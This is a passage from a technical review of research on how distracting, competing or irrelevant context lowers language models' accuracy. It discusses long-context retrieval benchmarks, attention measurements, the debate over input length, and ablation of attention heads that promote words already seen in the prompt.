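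The numbers are also small. Claude's 11-point drop from filler to same-format records was the only statistically significant contrast, and it came from four errors in 36 responses against none in 32. Chance could easily produce that gap, so the ranking of same-format above near-alias records is uncertain. The API rejected 96% of the calls to Gemma. GPT-4.1 cited the correct record every time, even when it gave the wrong castle, so its few errors came after it had found the evidence.

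The result is clearer for same-domain records, which shared the question's topic but differed in format and attribute, and did no measurable harm. A shared format is not always harmful either. In a separate test, Ghaffari and colleagues hid a secret code among up to 100 other codes that had the same numeric format but different labels, such as "backup code", and Gemma-3-4B found the right one every time.

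### Evidence that shares no words with the question

The margin between gold passage and distractor can also shrink when the gold passage matches the question poorly. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) built the *NoLiMa* benchmark to test this case. They hide one sentence in a long stretch of book text and ask a question that shares almost no words with it. For example, the sentence mentions that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is which character cannot eat Brandade, so the model has to know that Brandade contains fish.

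Models that answer well in short contexts of at most 1,000 tokens do much worse in long ones. The table shows accuracy on Adobe Research's *NoLiMa* benchmark, taken from its repository, where results were last added in July 2025.

| Model | Short | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.0 | 87.5 | 79.8 | 64.7 |
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 89.2 | 69.7 | 56.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3 | 72.1 | 42.7 | – |
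| Gemma 3 27B | 88.6 | 32.7 | 9.5 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.7 | 31.9 | 14.2 | – |

Reasoning before answering did not reliably prevent the decline. On the ten hardest question-and-sentence pairs, OpenAI's o3 fell from 100 to 58.5 at 32,000 tokens and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 99.1 to 58.6. Both still beat GPT-4.1, which answers without reasoning first and scored 45.4. The other five reasoning models did worse than GPT-4.1, scoring between 11.7 and 31.1.

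The surrounding text in these tests is ordinary prose rather than near-miss passages. When Modarressi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence containing the question's keyword, accuracy fell further. In that version, the only literal match in the context is in the irrelevant sentence, not in the evidence.

Oskin compared the two kinds of match directly. Each document contained a seven-digit code with a key word, plus three decoy codes in the same format. The question identified the code either by its key word or by a description with no content word in common.

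| Model | Description, 1,000 tokens back | Description, far back | Key word, far back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (far = 32,000 tokens) | 95% | 6 of 81 | 72 of 81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (far = 128,000) | 89% | 7 of 81 | 15 of 16 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (far = 128,000) | 99% | 0 of 82 | 77 of 82 |

The models could use a description when the code was nearby, but at a distance they needed the word itself. Mistral-7B scored 9 of 81 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 13, both below the quarter expected from picking one of the four codes at random, so the failures are not simply ties between the code and its decoys. When the models first wrote down the name of the described thing, their scores rose to 56 and 61. Once the name is in the text, later tokens can match it literally.

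Oskin concludes that models read distant text by matching words, but all three models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and some newer ones do not have this limit. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, adapted four NoLiMa sentences to contexts of up to a million characters and asked models to cite the lines they relied on. Gemini 3 Flash cited the hidden sentence in 99.5% of cases and GPT-5 in 95.1%, compared with 64.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 26.1% for the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. Unlike standard NoLiMa scores, these figures come from a version in which a second hidden sentence states the background fact, which may supply the missing word match. Models that reason before answering can also name the thing first, as in Oskin's test.

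Matching by meaning seems to rely partly on different attention heads than literal copying does. Gema and colleagues replaced the query vectors of selected heads in Qwen3-8B with averages, which removes what is specific to the current question. They then measured how much the model's answers to NoLiMa questions overlapped with the correct answers. The score fell from 0.40 to zero when they altered the 50 heads that contributed most to correct answers on such questions, but only to 0.29 when they altered the 50 heads that ranked highest on a literal copying test. A near miss that repeats the question's words may therefore attract different heads than one that resembles the question only in meaning.

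### The right item in the wrong place

Most current models encode position by rotating queries and keys through angles proportional to their positions, so the attention score between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. Each pair of dimensions rotates at its own rate. In Mistral-7B, the fastest pair completes a turn every six tokens and the slowest every five million. Fast pairs distinguish neighbouring tokens, while slow pairs barely rotate over a whole document.

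For keys more than 1,000 tokens back, Oskin found that the 15 slowest of the 64 pairs contributed 59% of the score, compared with 23% if all pairs counted equally. A distant match should therefore depend little on exact position. To test this, Oskin changed the recorded positions of distant tokens in 25 ways, including giving them all the same position. Mistral-7B still found a single hidden number in all 7,500 trials.

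Position matters more in other settings. Ghaffari and colleagues averaged Gemma-3-4B's attention to distractor sentences by their position in the prompt. With 20 or 50 distractors, sentences near the beginning and end received more attention than those in the middle, whatever they contained. Position also affects retrieval when the question and the evidence share no words. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the rotation according to the question. The method raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score from 36.7 to 56.5 at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2 to 29.1 at 32,000. But moving the evidence closer did not help in Oskin's test, where Mistral-7B answered 1 of 25 description questions either way.

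The N-back task, a memory test from psychology, isolates the effect of position almost completely. A subject sees a series of letters and reports for each one whether it matches the letter N places earlier. A lure is a letter that matches one at a nearby but wrong distance, such as three places back when N is 2, so its content and format are right and only its position is wrong. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters on this task. At N = 2, the median model wrongly reported a match on 79% of lures one place off, compared with 4% of other non-matching letters.

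Gong then measured which lines the five heads most important to the task attended to. In about 90% of cases where the model correctly reported a match, these heads gave the line N places back at least as much attention as either neighbouring line. This fell to about 25% when the model correctly reported no match. The heads apparently attend to the current letter wherever it occurred earlier, rather than to a fixed distance back. On 91% to 96% of the lures that the model mistook for matches, a neighbouring line, usually the lure's, received more attention than the line N places back.

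The models' activations nevertheless contained the information needed to reject the lures. A probe on the residual stream separated lures from true matches almost perfectly at N = 2, and it correctly classified 95% of the lures that the model had mistaken for matches. Gong also tested two interventions, measuring how well each model distinguished matches from non-matches, in units of the spread of its responses. Sharpening the attention of the top three heads improved this measure by a median of 0.03 or 0.05, depending on the degree of sharpening. Removing half of the letter information from every earlier item except the correct one improved it by a median of 0.60. The second intervention requires knowing which item is correct, so it can test the cause of the errors but can't be used to fix them.

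Gong concludes that the models locate items well but use them poorly because the content of other items interferes. This fits the true matches that the models missed, where attention was on the right line in at least 84% of cases. For lures, however, attention went to the wrong item, and the model then failed to discount it. In the N-back task, reading the lure is harmless if the model also takes the lure's position into account, but in question answering, a head that copies a year from the wrong passage has already added a wrong answer to the residual stream.

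### From accuracy to scores

The record-lookup and NoLiMa experiments change the text and measure accuracy, which is only indirect evidence of what happened to the match. Accuracy could fall because the distractor scored higher, the evidence scored lower or later layers failed, as when GPT-4.1 gave correct citations with wrong answers.

Gao and colleagues measured scores, but they chose near-miss passages with a keyword formula, so passages that shared more words with the question also shared more of its topic. Oskin's census separates match length from distance, but it uses novels and includes no question to answer.

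Gong came closest to separating the causes inside the score, using 300 small networks with a single attention layer. Their scores are the sum of a content term, which depends on the two letters, and a position term, which depends on the distance between them. Two copies of the same letter therefore differ only in the position term. At N = 1, the position term was 4.5 points higher at the right distance than at a neighbouring one, which would give a copy at the neighbouring distance about 1% of the weight of a copy at the right one. But in a lure trial, the right place holds a different letter, so the lure has the higher content term. Across the 300 networks, the size of the position gap did not predict how often lures caused errors (correlation −0.03).

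A similar measurement in a language model would compare passages that differ in one respect at a time. For example, "The Harwick Tunnel opened to traffic in 1958" and "Cars began using the Harwick Tunnel in 1958" give the same fact in different words. If both were the same distance from the question, the difference between their scores in the retrieval heads would measure the effect of wording alone.

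## Measuring attention when models answer correctly and wrongly

If attention explains distraction, a model should attend less to the evidence, or more to the distractors, on the questions it gets wrong. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) tested this by comparing attention with answers in 126,473 individual trials on five open-weight models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

### One secret code in a long prompt

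Each of Liu's prompts contains one evidence statement, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", at a random depth. The prompt ends with a question about the river's code and the opening words of the answer, so the model only has to supply the number. Liu built four versions of each prompt:

- *Short* prompts contain only the evidence and the question.
- *Neutral* prompts add random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence.
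- *Competing* prompts fill the same positions with statements in the evidence's template, each about a noun drawn at random from a list of 51.
- *Masked* prompts contain filler that later tokens cannot read. The position numbers still count through it, so the evidence is as far from the question as it would be with visible filler.

The outcome is the probability that the model gives to the correct code. Liu defines the loss as log(p_short / p), where p_short is that probability in the short version and p is its value in the version under test. A loss of 1 nat means the probability has fallen by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7.

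Liu measured attention in the eight heads that put the most weight on the evidence in the short version. a* is the share of these heads' attention that goes from the last token of the prompt to the evidence, averaged over the eight. Because the selection uses only short prompts, it cannot favour heads whose attention happens to track errors in long ones. But a head that attends to the evidence doesn't necessarily copy the code from it, and Liu did not check whether these eight do.

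### The cost of neutral and competing text

These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens, with numbers as the filler in the neutral and masked versions:

| Version | Median loss (nats) | Factor by which the probability fell |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.004 | 1.004 |
| Masked | 1.20 | 3.3 |
| Competing | 4.76 | 117 |

With neutral filler, this model's accuracy was 0.96 to 1.00 at every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, but with competing statements it was 0.11 to 0.21. Neutral filler also caused almost no loss in three of the other models, though Liu tested them only up to about 4,000 tokens. The exception was OLMo-2-1B, which lost 0.57 nats at 2,048 tokens and answered 91% of questions correctly.

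Most of the damage came from statements that gave the river a different code, which occurred because Liu drew the nouns at random. A 2,048-token prompt contained 3.2 of these competing statements on average, and a 32,000-token prompt contained about 50. The table compares prompts of up to 2,048 tokens with and without competing statements. Its last two columns show how much of the variation in loss a straight-line fit explains, using either attention or length as the predictor.

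| Model | Mean loss, no rival | Mean loss, one or more rivals | Variance explained by log(1/a*) | Variance explained by log length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.18 | 1.81 | 35% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.02 | 2.24 | 58% | 5% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.02 | 1.38 | 41% | 7% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.06 | 2.80 | 35% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.34 | 3.24 | 45% | 8% |

Accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00 without a rival and 0.25 to 0.52 with at least one. Performance got worse as the number of rivals increased. In Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens, the mean loss was 0.03 nats with no rival, 1.37 with one, 2.24 with two and 3.26 with five.

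These losses are hard to interpret as distraction. Like the decoys in Ghaffari and colleagues' secret-code test, a rival is a conflicting claim. The prompt gives the river two codes and doesn't show which is right. A model that picked one of the two at random, giving it 93% of the probability and the other 7%, would have an average loss of 1.37 nats, the same as the measured figure. A model that divided its probability evenly among 51 codes would lose 3.9 nats, not far below the median of 4.76 at 32,000 tokens.

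### How closely attention tracks the loss

Attention on the evidence is nevertheless a much better predictor than length. In the short prompts, a* was between 0.51 and 0.77, depending on the model, and with competing filler it fell to between 0.17 and 0.31. In longer prompts, between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, log(1/a*) explained 32% of the variance in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 33% in Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 2% and 3% for log length. This comparison somewhat favors attention, because length varied only fourfold in each of these analyses. When Liu extended the SmolLM2 analysis up to the model's limit of 8,000 tokens, attention explained 45% of the variance and length 18%.

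After accounting for a*, the number of rivals explains at most 4 more percentage points of the variance. A rival's effect on the answer is therefore reflected almost entirely in how much attention weight remains on the evidence. This is consistent with the heads reading one of the conflicting statements and the model answering with the code from that statement.

The loss rose faster than it would if the probability of the right code were proportional to a*. Proportionality would add 1 nat of loss for every 1-nat increase in log(1/a*), but the fitted slopes were between 1.4 and 4.0. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until a* fell to about 0.35 and then rose steeply. Liu describes this as a threshold, where attention to the evidence can fall to about half its short-prompt level before the model fails abruptly. Attention to the evidence would also halve if a single rival received exactly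 as much attention as the evidence, so the threshold may simply mark the point at which a rival begins to receive more. In that case, we could infer little from it about prompts with many weak distractors, where the evidence can lose more than half its attention and still receive more than any one distractor.

The trials without a rival are the relevant ones for distraction in the narrower sense. In those trials, log(1/a*) explained only 2% to 10% of the variance, but losses were small, so there was little to explain. The main correlation therefore depends on prompts that contradict themselves.

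### Does a shared format do harm?

Liu also inserted up to five statements that shared the template but not the noun. The number of these statements explained less than 0.3% of the variance in loss. In Ghaffari and colleagues' record-lookup experiment, however, records in the same format as the evidence were the most harmful of the four kinds tested.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments compared different things. None of the records in the lookup experiment gave a second answer for the character in the question. Even the near-alias records were about other people with the same surname. Same-format records were therefore the most harmful in a set that excluded rival answers, which did nearly all the harm in Liu's data. The sizes of the effects also overlap. GPT-4.1 did about as well among same-format records as Liu's small models did without a rival answer,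 and only Claude Sonnet 4 and the sparsely tested Gemma 3 12B did clearly worse.

The number of statements also differed. The lookup prompts held 299 distractor records. The average number of rivals implies that Liu's 512-token prompts held about 40 statements and the 2,048-token prompts about 160. Every competing prompt of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one rival, so Liu's results don't isolate the effect of format at the scale of the lookup experiment. A small harm from each record could add up over several hundred records.

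Ghaffari and colleagues' results from secret-code tests agree with Liu's. Codes with other labels did not reduce accuracy, but when every distractor repeated the evidence sentence with a different number, Gemma-3-4B's accuracy was 7% or lower with 20, 50 or 100 distractors.

In realistic prompts, passages other than rivals can also compete with the evidence. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) describes a test on retrieved passages in which none of the distractors contained the answer. Replacing the top-ranked distractors with lower-ranked ones from the same collection recovered some of the lost answers, even though the number of passages stayed the same and the length barely changed. Liu's neutral filler contains nothing like these passages, so it can be harmless even if ordinary irrelevant documents are not.

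### The dispute over length alone

The masked version of Liu's task is a response to *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025). Their prompts contained the evidence first, then filler, then the question. They separately asked the models to recite the evidence word for word, to rule out failures to find it. With about 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than without filler.

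Essays might distract the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with whitespace and finally masked the filler completely. Accuracy still fell:

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, no filler | With 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral-7B, no filler | With 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 listed variables | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
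| Exam questions (MMLU) | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

No irrelevant token could receive attention in these runs. Du and colleagues concluded that input length alone hurts performance, even without distraction.

Liu found the same effect on MMLU, where Qwen2.5-7B lost 11 to 18 points with 7,500 or more masked tokens. The secret-code task included a comparison that the original experiment lacked, in which the same filler was left visible. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy was 0.96 to 0.99 with visible filler and 0.48 to 0.54 with masked filler. The distance from evidence to question was the same in both conditions, and masked tokens can't compete for attention, so neither factor can explain the lower accuracy with masked filler.

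Liu attributes the effect to the masking itself. Masking filler is equivalent to deleting it and leaving a gap of thousands in the position numbers, which is how Liu implemented the MMLU test. Such gaps never occur in training. The explanation is plausible, but Liu did not test it directly, for example by training a model on text with such gaps. The size of the effect also varies by model. Masking worsened the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B's results by only 0.1 to 0.4 nats.

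One of Du and colleagues' results also suggests that position numbers contribute to the loss. On the programming task, 30,000 masked tokens lowered Llama's score by 50 points, while the same number of visible spaces lowered it by 19.4. They also connect their findings to earlier work that attributes the problem to a bias, learned in training, toward certain positions. Both sides therefore suspect the position numbers, but they disagree about whether the resulting loss should count as an effect of length.

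There is also evidence for a length effect without masking. When Du and colleagues put the whitespace before the evidence, so that the evidence was right next to the question, accuracy still fell by up to 20 points in Llama and 17 in Mistral. But whitespace can lower accuracy more than other padding does. Liu compared three kinds of padding on MMLU with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which scored 59.1% without padding. With 4,096 tokens of padding, it scored 57.5% if the padding was visible neutral text, 53.9% if it was masked and 36.0% if it was whitespace. Whitespace did not cause a similar drop at 2,048 tokens.

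Input length up to 32,000 tokens seems to have little effect on finding a single fact, at least in the one model tested at that length. Length may still affect reasoning. Liu doesn't compare results with visible text on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens and accepts that length could possibly have an effect there. Larger models were also less sensitive in Du and colleagues' whitespace tests, though not uniformly. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 summed the variables perfectly with up to 30,000 spaces in the prompt. On school arithmetic with 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points and Gemini gained 6.

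### Attention on the misleading text

Other researchers have measured attention on the distractor instead of the evidence. Lee and colleagues, whose benchmark showed large performance drops in reasoning models, examined Qwen3-4B-Thinking on simple arithmetic problems with misleading text added. In one example, a question about a cat and a dog also gives a 46% probability that the animals have certain weights. The model put far more strong attention on the added text when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly.

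This evidence is direct but limited. It concerns distraction in the strict sense, since the additions don't answer the question, but Lee and colleagues present the comparison as a single plot and don't state which heads or layers it covers or how large the difference is. They also point out that a model may attend to a distractor to identify and dismiss it. A reasoning model writes many tokens before its answer, and if it has already started to calculate with the irrelevant percentage, later tokens will read that percentage again. Some of the extra attention may therefore result from the mistake.

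A similar pattern appears when the misleading text is a false claim. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) examines prompts in which a user states a belief and then asks whether they hold it. Before the model wrote anything, the researchers measured attention from the last prompt token to the claim, averaged over all heads and layers. In all ten models, the claim received more attention on wrongly answered questions, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. Longer claims receive more attention because they have more tokens, so the researchers also fitted a regression that includes claim length. However, the claim is part of what the question asks about, so it isn't irrelevant context.

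Training can also raise both accuracy and attention to the evidence. *LongCrafter* (2026) introduces a training set built around linked pieces of evidence. Models trained on it found the right document almost every time, wherever it appeared, and put more attention on the evidence than models trained on comparison datasets. A model trained on one of those datasets fell to about 40% accuracy when the evidence came late in the prompt. Since the training changed the whole model, the extra attention may be only one of several improvements.

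### Attention as cause or symptom

Liu calls the results of the secret-code task predictive rather than causal, because the experiment measured attention and loss in the same run and did not manipulate a*. At least three explanations fit the correlation. The evidence may lose so much attention that too little of its content reaches the final position. Alternatively, heads that read the rival's code may cause the error by writing a wrong number into the residual stream, while a* falls only because attention weights must sum to 1. Finally, earlier layers may already have favoured one code, and the eight heads then read the statement that matches it.

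An intervention could help distinguish these explanations. A researcher could take a prompt that the model gets wrong and raise a* in the eight heads to its level in the short version, taking the added weight from neutral tokens and leaving the rival's weight unchanged. If the model erred because it attended too weakly to the evidence, it should now give the right code. If the rival's code caused the error, the error could persist, because that code would keep its full weight. If earlier layers had already determined the answer, changing these heads might make little difference.

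## Ablation experiments: heads that promote words seen in the context

Ablation can narrow down which heads cause errors, which can't be determined from correlations between attention and errors alone. Most ablation work on distraction examines contextual entrainment, in which a token's score rises merely because the token appeared earlier in the prompt.

### How much a word gains by appearing in the prompt

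Jingcheng Niu and colleagues coined the term in *Llama See, Llama Do*. They built prompts from 15 of the 47 relations in LRE, a dataset of facts in which a relation links a source to a target, as "capital" links Canada to Ottawa. Each prompt had a short context before the query. They tested GPT-2 XL, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, and Llama-3.1-8B with and without instruction tuning.

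The table gives averages for Llama-3.1-8B without instruction tuning. The example query is "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", and the dataset's answer is "orange".

| Context | Example | Logit of the context word | Probability of the context word | Logit of the correct word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | "On the inside, bananas are white." | +4.1 | 0.5% → 3% | +0.8 |
| Irrelevant | "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | +4.9 | 0.008% → 0.25% | −1.2 |
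| Random | "Promotion" | +4.0 | 0.03% → 0.35% | −1.2 |

Even a random word gained about four points. The researchers report that probability rose 10- to 100-fold, which matches their averages for irrelevant and random words in all five models. Words from related statements started with higher probabilities, which rose only about four- to sevenfold. In Llama-3.1-8B, all of these words remained far less likely than the correct word, whose average probability was between 34% and 47%.

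A fourth kind of context was a false statement about another subject, such as "On the inside, bananas are green." It is unrelated to mangoes, so it is a distractor and not a rival answer. The false word consistently gained more than the true one. The researchers take this as a sign that meaning affects the size of entrainment, but they don't explain why falsehood should increase it.

Entrainment resembles induction, but induction needs a repeated token as a trigger, and a single random word doesn't provide one. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja and colleagues tested this difference on heads they had selected for copying. They changed prompts of the form A B … A to C B … A, which removes the trigger but leaves B in place. The heads kept 7% to 26% of their direct contribution to B's logit, while induction heads kept at most 4%. The selected heads can therefore copy without a trigger, though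 most of their copying in this test depended on one.

### Searching for the heads

Testing heads one at a time can miss heads that matter only in combination, and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, far too many to try every combination. Niu and colleagues therefore trained an on/off mask over all the heads at once. In simplified notation, the search works like this:

1. Each head i gets a trainable number αᵢ. The higher it is, the more likely the search is to switch the head off.
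2. At every training step, the search adds random noise gᵢ and computes sᵢ = σ((αᵢ + gᵢ)/τ). The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a lower temperature τ pushes that value toward one end or the other. This is the Gumbel-Sigmoid relaxation.
3. The search rounds sᵢ to 0 or 1. If the result is 1, it sets the head's output to zero.
4. It runs the model on prompts with a distractor and computes the loss: the distractor's logit, minus the correct token's logit, plus λ times the average of σ(αᵢ) over all heads. The last term is the sparsity penalty, which discourages switching off many heads.
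5. It adjusts the αᵢ to reduce the loss and leaves the model's own weights alone. Rounding gives no usable gradient, so the search uses the gradient of the unrounded sᵢ instead.

The researchers ran a separate search for each relation, using 80% of its data for training, 10% for choosing the final mask, and 10% for testing it. The searches switched off from 30 heads (2.9%) for countries and their languages to 110 (10.7%) for products and their makers. The researchers call these entrainment heads.

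The loss does not require a head to copy words from the context. With λ at 1 and 1,024 heads, switching off one more head adds a penalty of at most a thousandth of a point, so switching off any head that slightly favours the distractor, for whatever reason, can lower the loss. The final mask was chosen with a stricter penalty of 0.1 points per head.

### Switching the heads off

For capital cities, the search found 36 heads. One test prompt falsely called Moscow the capital of Germany and then asked for the capital of Nigeria. "Berlin" and "Moscow" were the model's second and fourth most likely next tokens, and with the heads off they fell to 53rd and 68th. These are the averages for the whole test set:

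| Condition | Correct token's logit | Distractor's logit | Difference | Distractor's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context, heads on | 19.51 | 8.75 | 10.76 | 1,757 |
| Context, heads on | 20.68 | 12.99 | 7.69 | 38 |
| No context, heads off | 19.49 | 7.87 | 11.62 | 1,707 |
| Context, heads off | 21.21 | 8.01 | 13.20 | 1,290 |

The context raised the distractor's logit by 4.24 points with the heads on but by only 0.14 with them off, so the ablation removed nearly all the entrainment on this relation. It did not correct any errors because the correct token already ranked first in every condition.

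The side effects were small on average. Accuracy on ten subjects from the MMLU exam fell from 56.3% to 55.5%, and scores on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation fell by at most 3.6 points. On the 15 relations without any distractor, the share of queries for which the expected answer ranked first fell from 56% to 55%. Some individual relations changed more. The share fell from 72% to 54.5% for the countries of landmarks and rose from 37% to 60% for languages. The researchers consider this measure unstable because some queries have several good answers (an apple can be green), so they prefer to count an answer as correct if it is among the top three or top ten.

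### One set of heads per relation, or a shared set

Each search returned a different set, so Niu and colleagues concluded that entrainment heads are specific to a relation. Two of their own results weaken that conclusion. When they repeated the capital-city search five times, any two runs shared only 32% to 55% of the heads that either had found. That is well above the 3% to 5% expected by chance, but when results vary this much within one relation, finding different sets for different relations is weak evidence that the heads are relation-specific. Switching off the capital-city heads also helped almost as much on largest cities as switching off that relation's own heads, though only about a quarter as much on company headquarters.

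In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) used prompts that pair a true fact with a query worded the same way, such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". The prompts covered 19 relation types in four families: associations such as countries and capitals, attributes such as colour, parts and wholes, and categories such as kinds of animal. They ran the mask search on each relation, on each family and on a mixture of all relations, then ablated the 80 highest-ranked heads in Llama-3.1-8B.

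The experiments measure the margin, which is the correct token's logit minus the distractor's. Recovery is the margin gained by ablation divided by the margin lost to the distractor, so a recovery of 1 means that ablation returns the margin to its value without the distractor. The analysis includes only the 1,722 of 2,280 prompts in which the model preferred the correct answer without the distractor and the distractor lowered the margin by at least half a point.

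| Heads ablated | 20 heads | 40 heads | 80 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared set, from the mixture of relations | 0.21 | 0.72 | 1.46 |
| Relation-specific sets | 0.30 | 0.65 | 1.40 |
| Heads that relation-specific searches rarely found | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The shared set did as well as sets tailored to each relation, and 75 of its 80 heads also appeared in at least one tailored set. Heads found on one relation also worked on others, with an average recovery of 0.96 within the same family and 0.84 in other families, while ablating 80 random heads made the margin slightly worse. Zheng and Shi conclude that each search finds a mixture of shared heads and heads that matter more for a particular family or relation. They saw the same pattern in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

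Turning off the shared heads also harmed recall less than turning off relation-specific heads. The intact model ranked the correct answer in its top three for 82.9% of LRE queries without a distractor, compared with 84.1% with the shared heads off and an average of 78.5% with relation-specific heads off. Zheng and Shi suggest that a search on one relation also picks up heads that the model needs to recall facts of that kind, whereas a search on many relations favours heads that promote distractors in all of them.

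These prompts don't separate entrainment from induction. In "The sparrow is a kind of bird. The rose is a kind of", the last four words, "is a kind of", also appear right before "bird", and this repetition strongly triggers induction heads. Some of the shared heads may be induction heads, which would explain why they work across relations.

### Why recovery can exceed 1

A recovery of 1.46 means that ablation raised the margin above its value without the distractor, not that the heads account for 146% of the distraction. Suppose a distractor lowers the margin from 6 to 4 and ablation raises it to 7. Recovery is the gain of 3 divided by the loss of 2, or 1.5. This can happen in at least three ways.

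Ablation can widen the margin even on prompts without a distractor. Zheng and Shi report a "clean harm" of −0.99 for the shared set, which seems to mean that the margin on these prompts grew by about a point. The search favors ablations that do this because it maximizes the margin and does not stop when the margin returns to its original value.

A related sentence can also raise the correct answer's logit. If ablation removes the boost to "Tokyo" but leaves the boost to "Beijing", the margin will exceed its original value. The capital-city results of Niu and colleagues fit this account. Recovery works out to 1.8, and the context still raised the correct token's logit by 1.7 points with the heads ablated.

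Recovery is a ratio, so the same gain yields a higher recovery when the distractor caused a smaller loss. Attribute relations had the smallest average loss (2.7 points) and the highest recovery from the shared set (1.80), while part-whole relations had the largest loss (4.8) and the lowest recovery (1.03). Dividing the shared set's average gain by the average loss gives about 1.3 instead of 1.46.

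Recovery is therefore a poor measure of how much of the mechanism a set of heads contains. Zheng and Shi also tested family sets in which they replaced every shared head with the next-ranked heads. Recovery fell from 1.31 to 0.96. They stress this drop, but the result also means that 80 entirely different heads can undo nearly the whole loss.

Zheng and Shi also tried a gentler intervention than zeroing the shared heads. They replaced the heads' outputs at the final position with those from the same query without the distractor. This recovered 60% of the lost margin in 100 prompts, compared with 6.5% for rarely found heads. The 60% better reflects the effect of the distractor's changes to these heads. It is lower than the 1.46 from zeroing, but the two aren't directly comparable because the zeroing applied at every position and the replacement only at the last.

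### Entrainment of whole sentences

A model's answer is usually longer than one token. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) measures how much more probable a whole sentence becomes as an answer when it has already appeared in the prompt. For example, Liu and Chu put "Paris is part of France." before the question "Which country is Tokyo in?" and scored the Paris sentence as a reply. They averaged the change in log-probability over the sentence's tokens.

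They found the effect in 26 models from seven families, and it also occurred with opinion statements based on the World Values Survey. For six models, they ran a separate search for heads on each of 16 LRE relations. Their loss stops rewarding changes once the model ranks its own answer above the repeated sentence, and it penalizes changes to the model's predictions without context. These additions should limit the overshooting seen in the other searches. The shared heads, those switched off in at least half of the 16 searches, make up 2% to 4% of each model's heads.

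| Heads switched off | Entrainment per token (nats) | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5 | 60.7 |
| Random, same number as shared | 2.01 | 73.4 | 58.8 |
| Shared | 1.11 | 75.2 | 64.5 |
| Relation-specific | 0.05 | 70.7 | 62.1 |

Without ablation, each token of the repeated sentence became about 7.5 times as probable on average. Switching off the shared heads roughly halved this increase, measured in log-probability, and switching off the relation-specific heads removed it almost completely. The relation-specific sets clearly had more effect here, unlike in Zheng and Shi's results, but Liu and Chu's shared sets were also much smaller, at 2% to 4% of heads compared with 8%.

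The ablations reduced entrainment much more than they improved accuracy. The context lowered accuracy by an average of 17 points. Removing nearly all the entrainment restored only 1.4 of those points, possibly because the ablation also damaged the models' ability to answer. Ablating the shared heads restored 3.8 points. The base version of Gemma-2-9B distorts these averages, since its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 7.8% and hardly recovered under any mask. In the other five models, ablating the shared heads restored a little under half of the loss.

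Instruction tuning had the opposite effect, protecting accuracy but leaving entrainment almost unchanged. A true statement about another subject lowered accuracy by 49 points in base Gemma-2-9B and by 7 in the tuned version. For Llama-3.1-8B, the losses were 35 and 6 points. With tuning, entrainment went from 2.42 to 2.32 in Gemma and from 2.11 to 2.14 in Llama. A model can apparently give a repeated sentence a much higher score without choosing it as the answer, so entrainment alone is a poor predictor of errors.

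### Changes with model size

Larger models resist some kinds of context better and others worse, according to Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*. They measured how far context raised the distractor's logit in two families of open models from 2023:

| Context | Cerebras-GPT, 111M | Cerebras-GPT, 13B | Pythia, 410M | Pythia, 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement about the queried subject | 9.69 | 2.30 | 4.85 | 2.06 |
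| Related true statement | 7.06 | 3.90 | 4.78 | 3.69 |
| Irrelevant statement | 3.02 | 4.61 | 2.09 | 2.72 |
| Random word | 0.82 | 1.97 | 1.68 | 2.78 |

A fitted power law, E = a·Nᵇ, relates entrainment (E), the rise in the distractor's logit, to the number of parameters (N). In Cerebras-GPT, the exponent b was −0.33 for false statements and +0.22 for random words. A tenfold larger model would therefore show about half as much entrainment by a false statement and about 1.6 times as much by a random word. The proposed explanation is that larger models copy more strongly but are also better at rejecting claims that conflict with what they have learned. The experiments did not cover individual heads, so they can't show whether there are two separate mechanisms.

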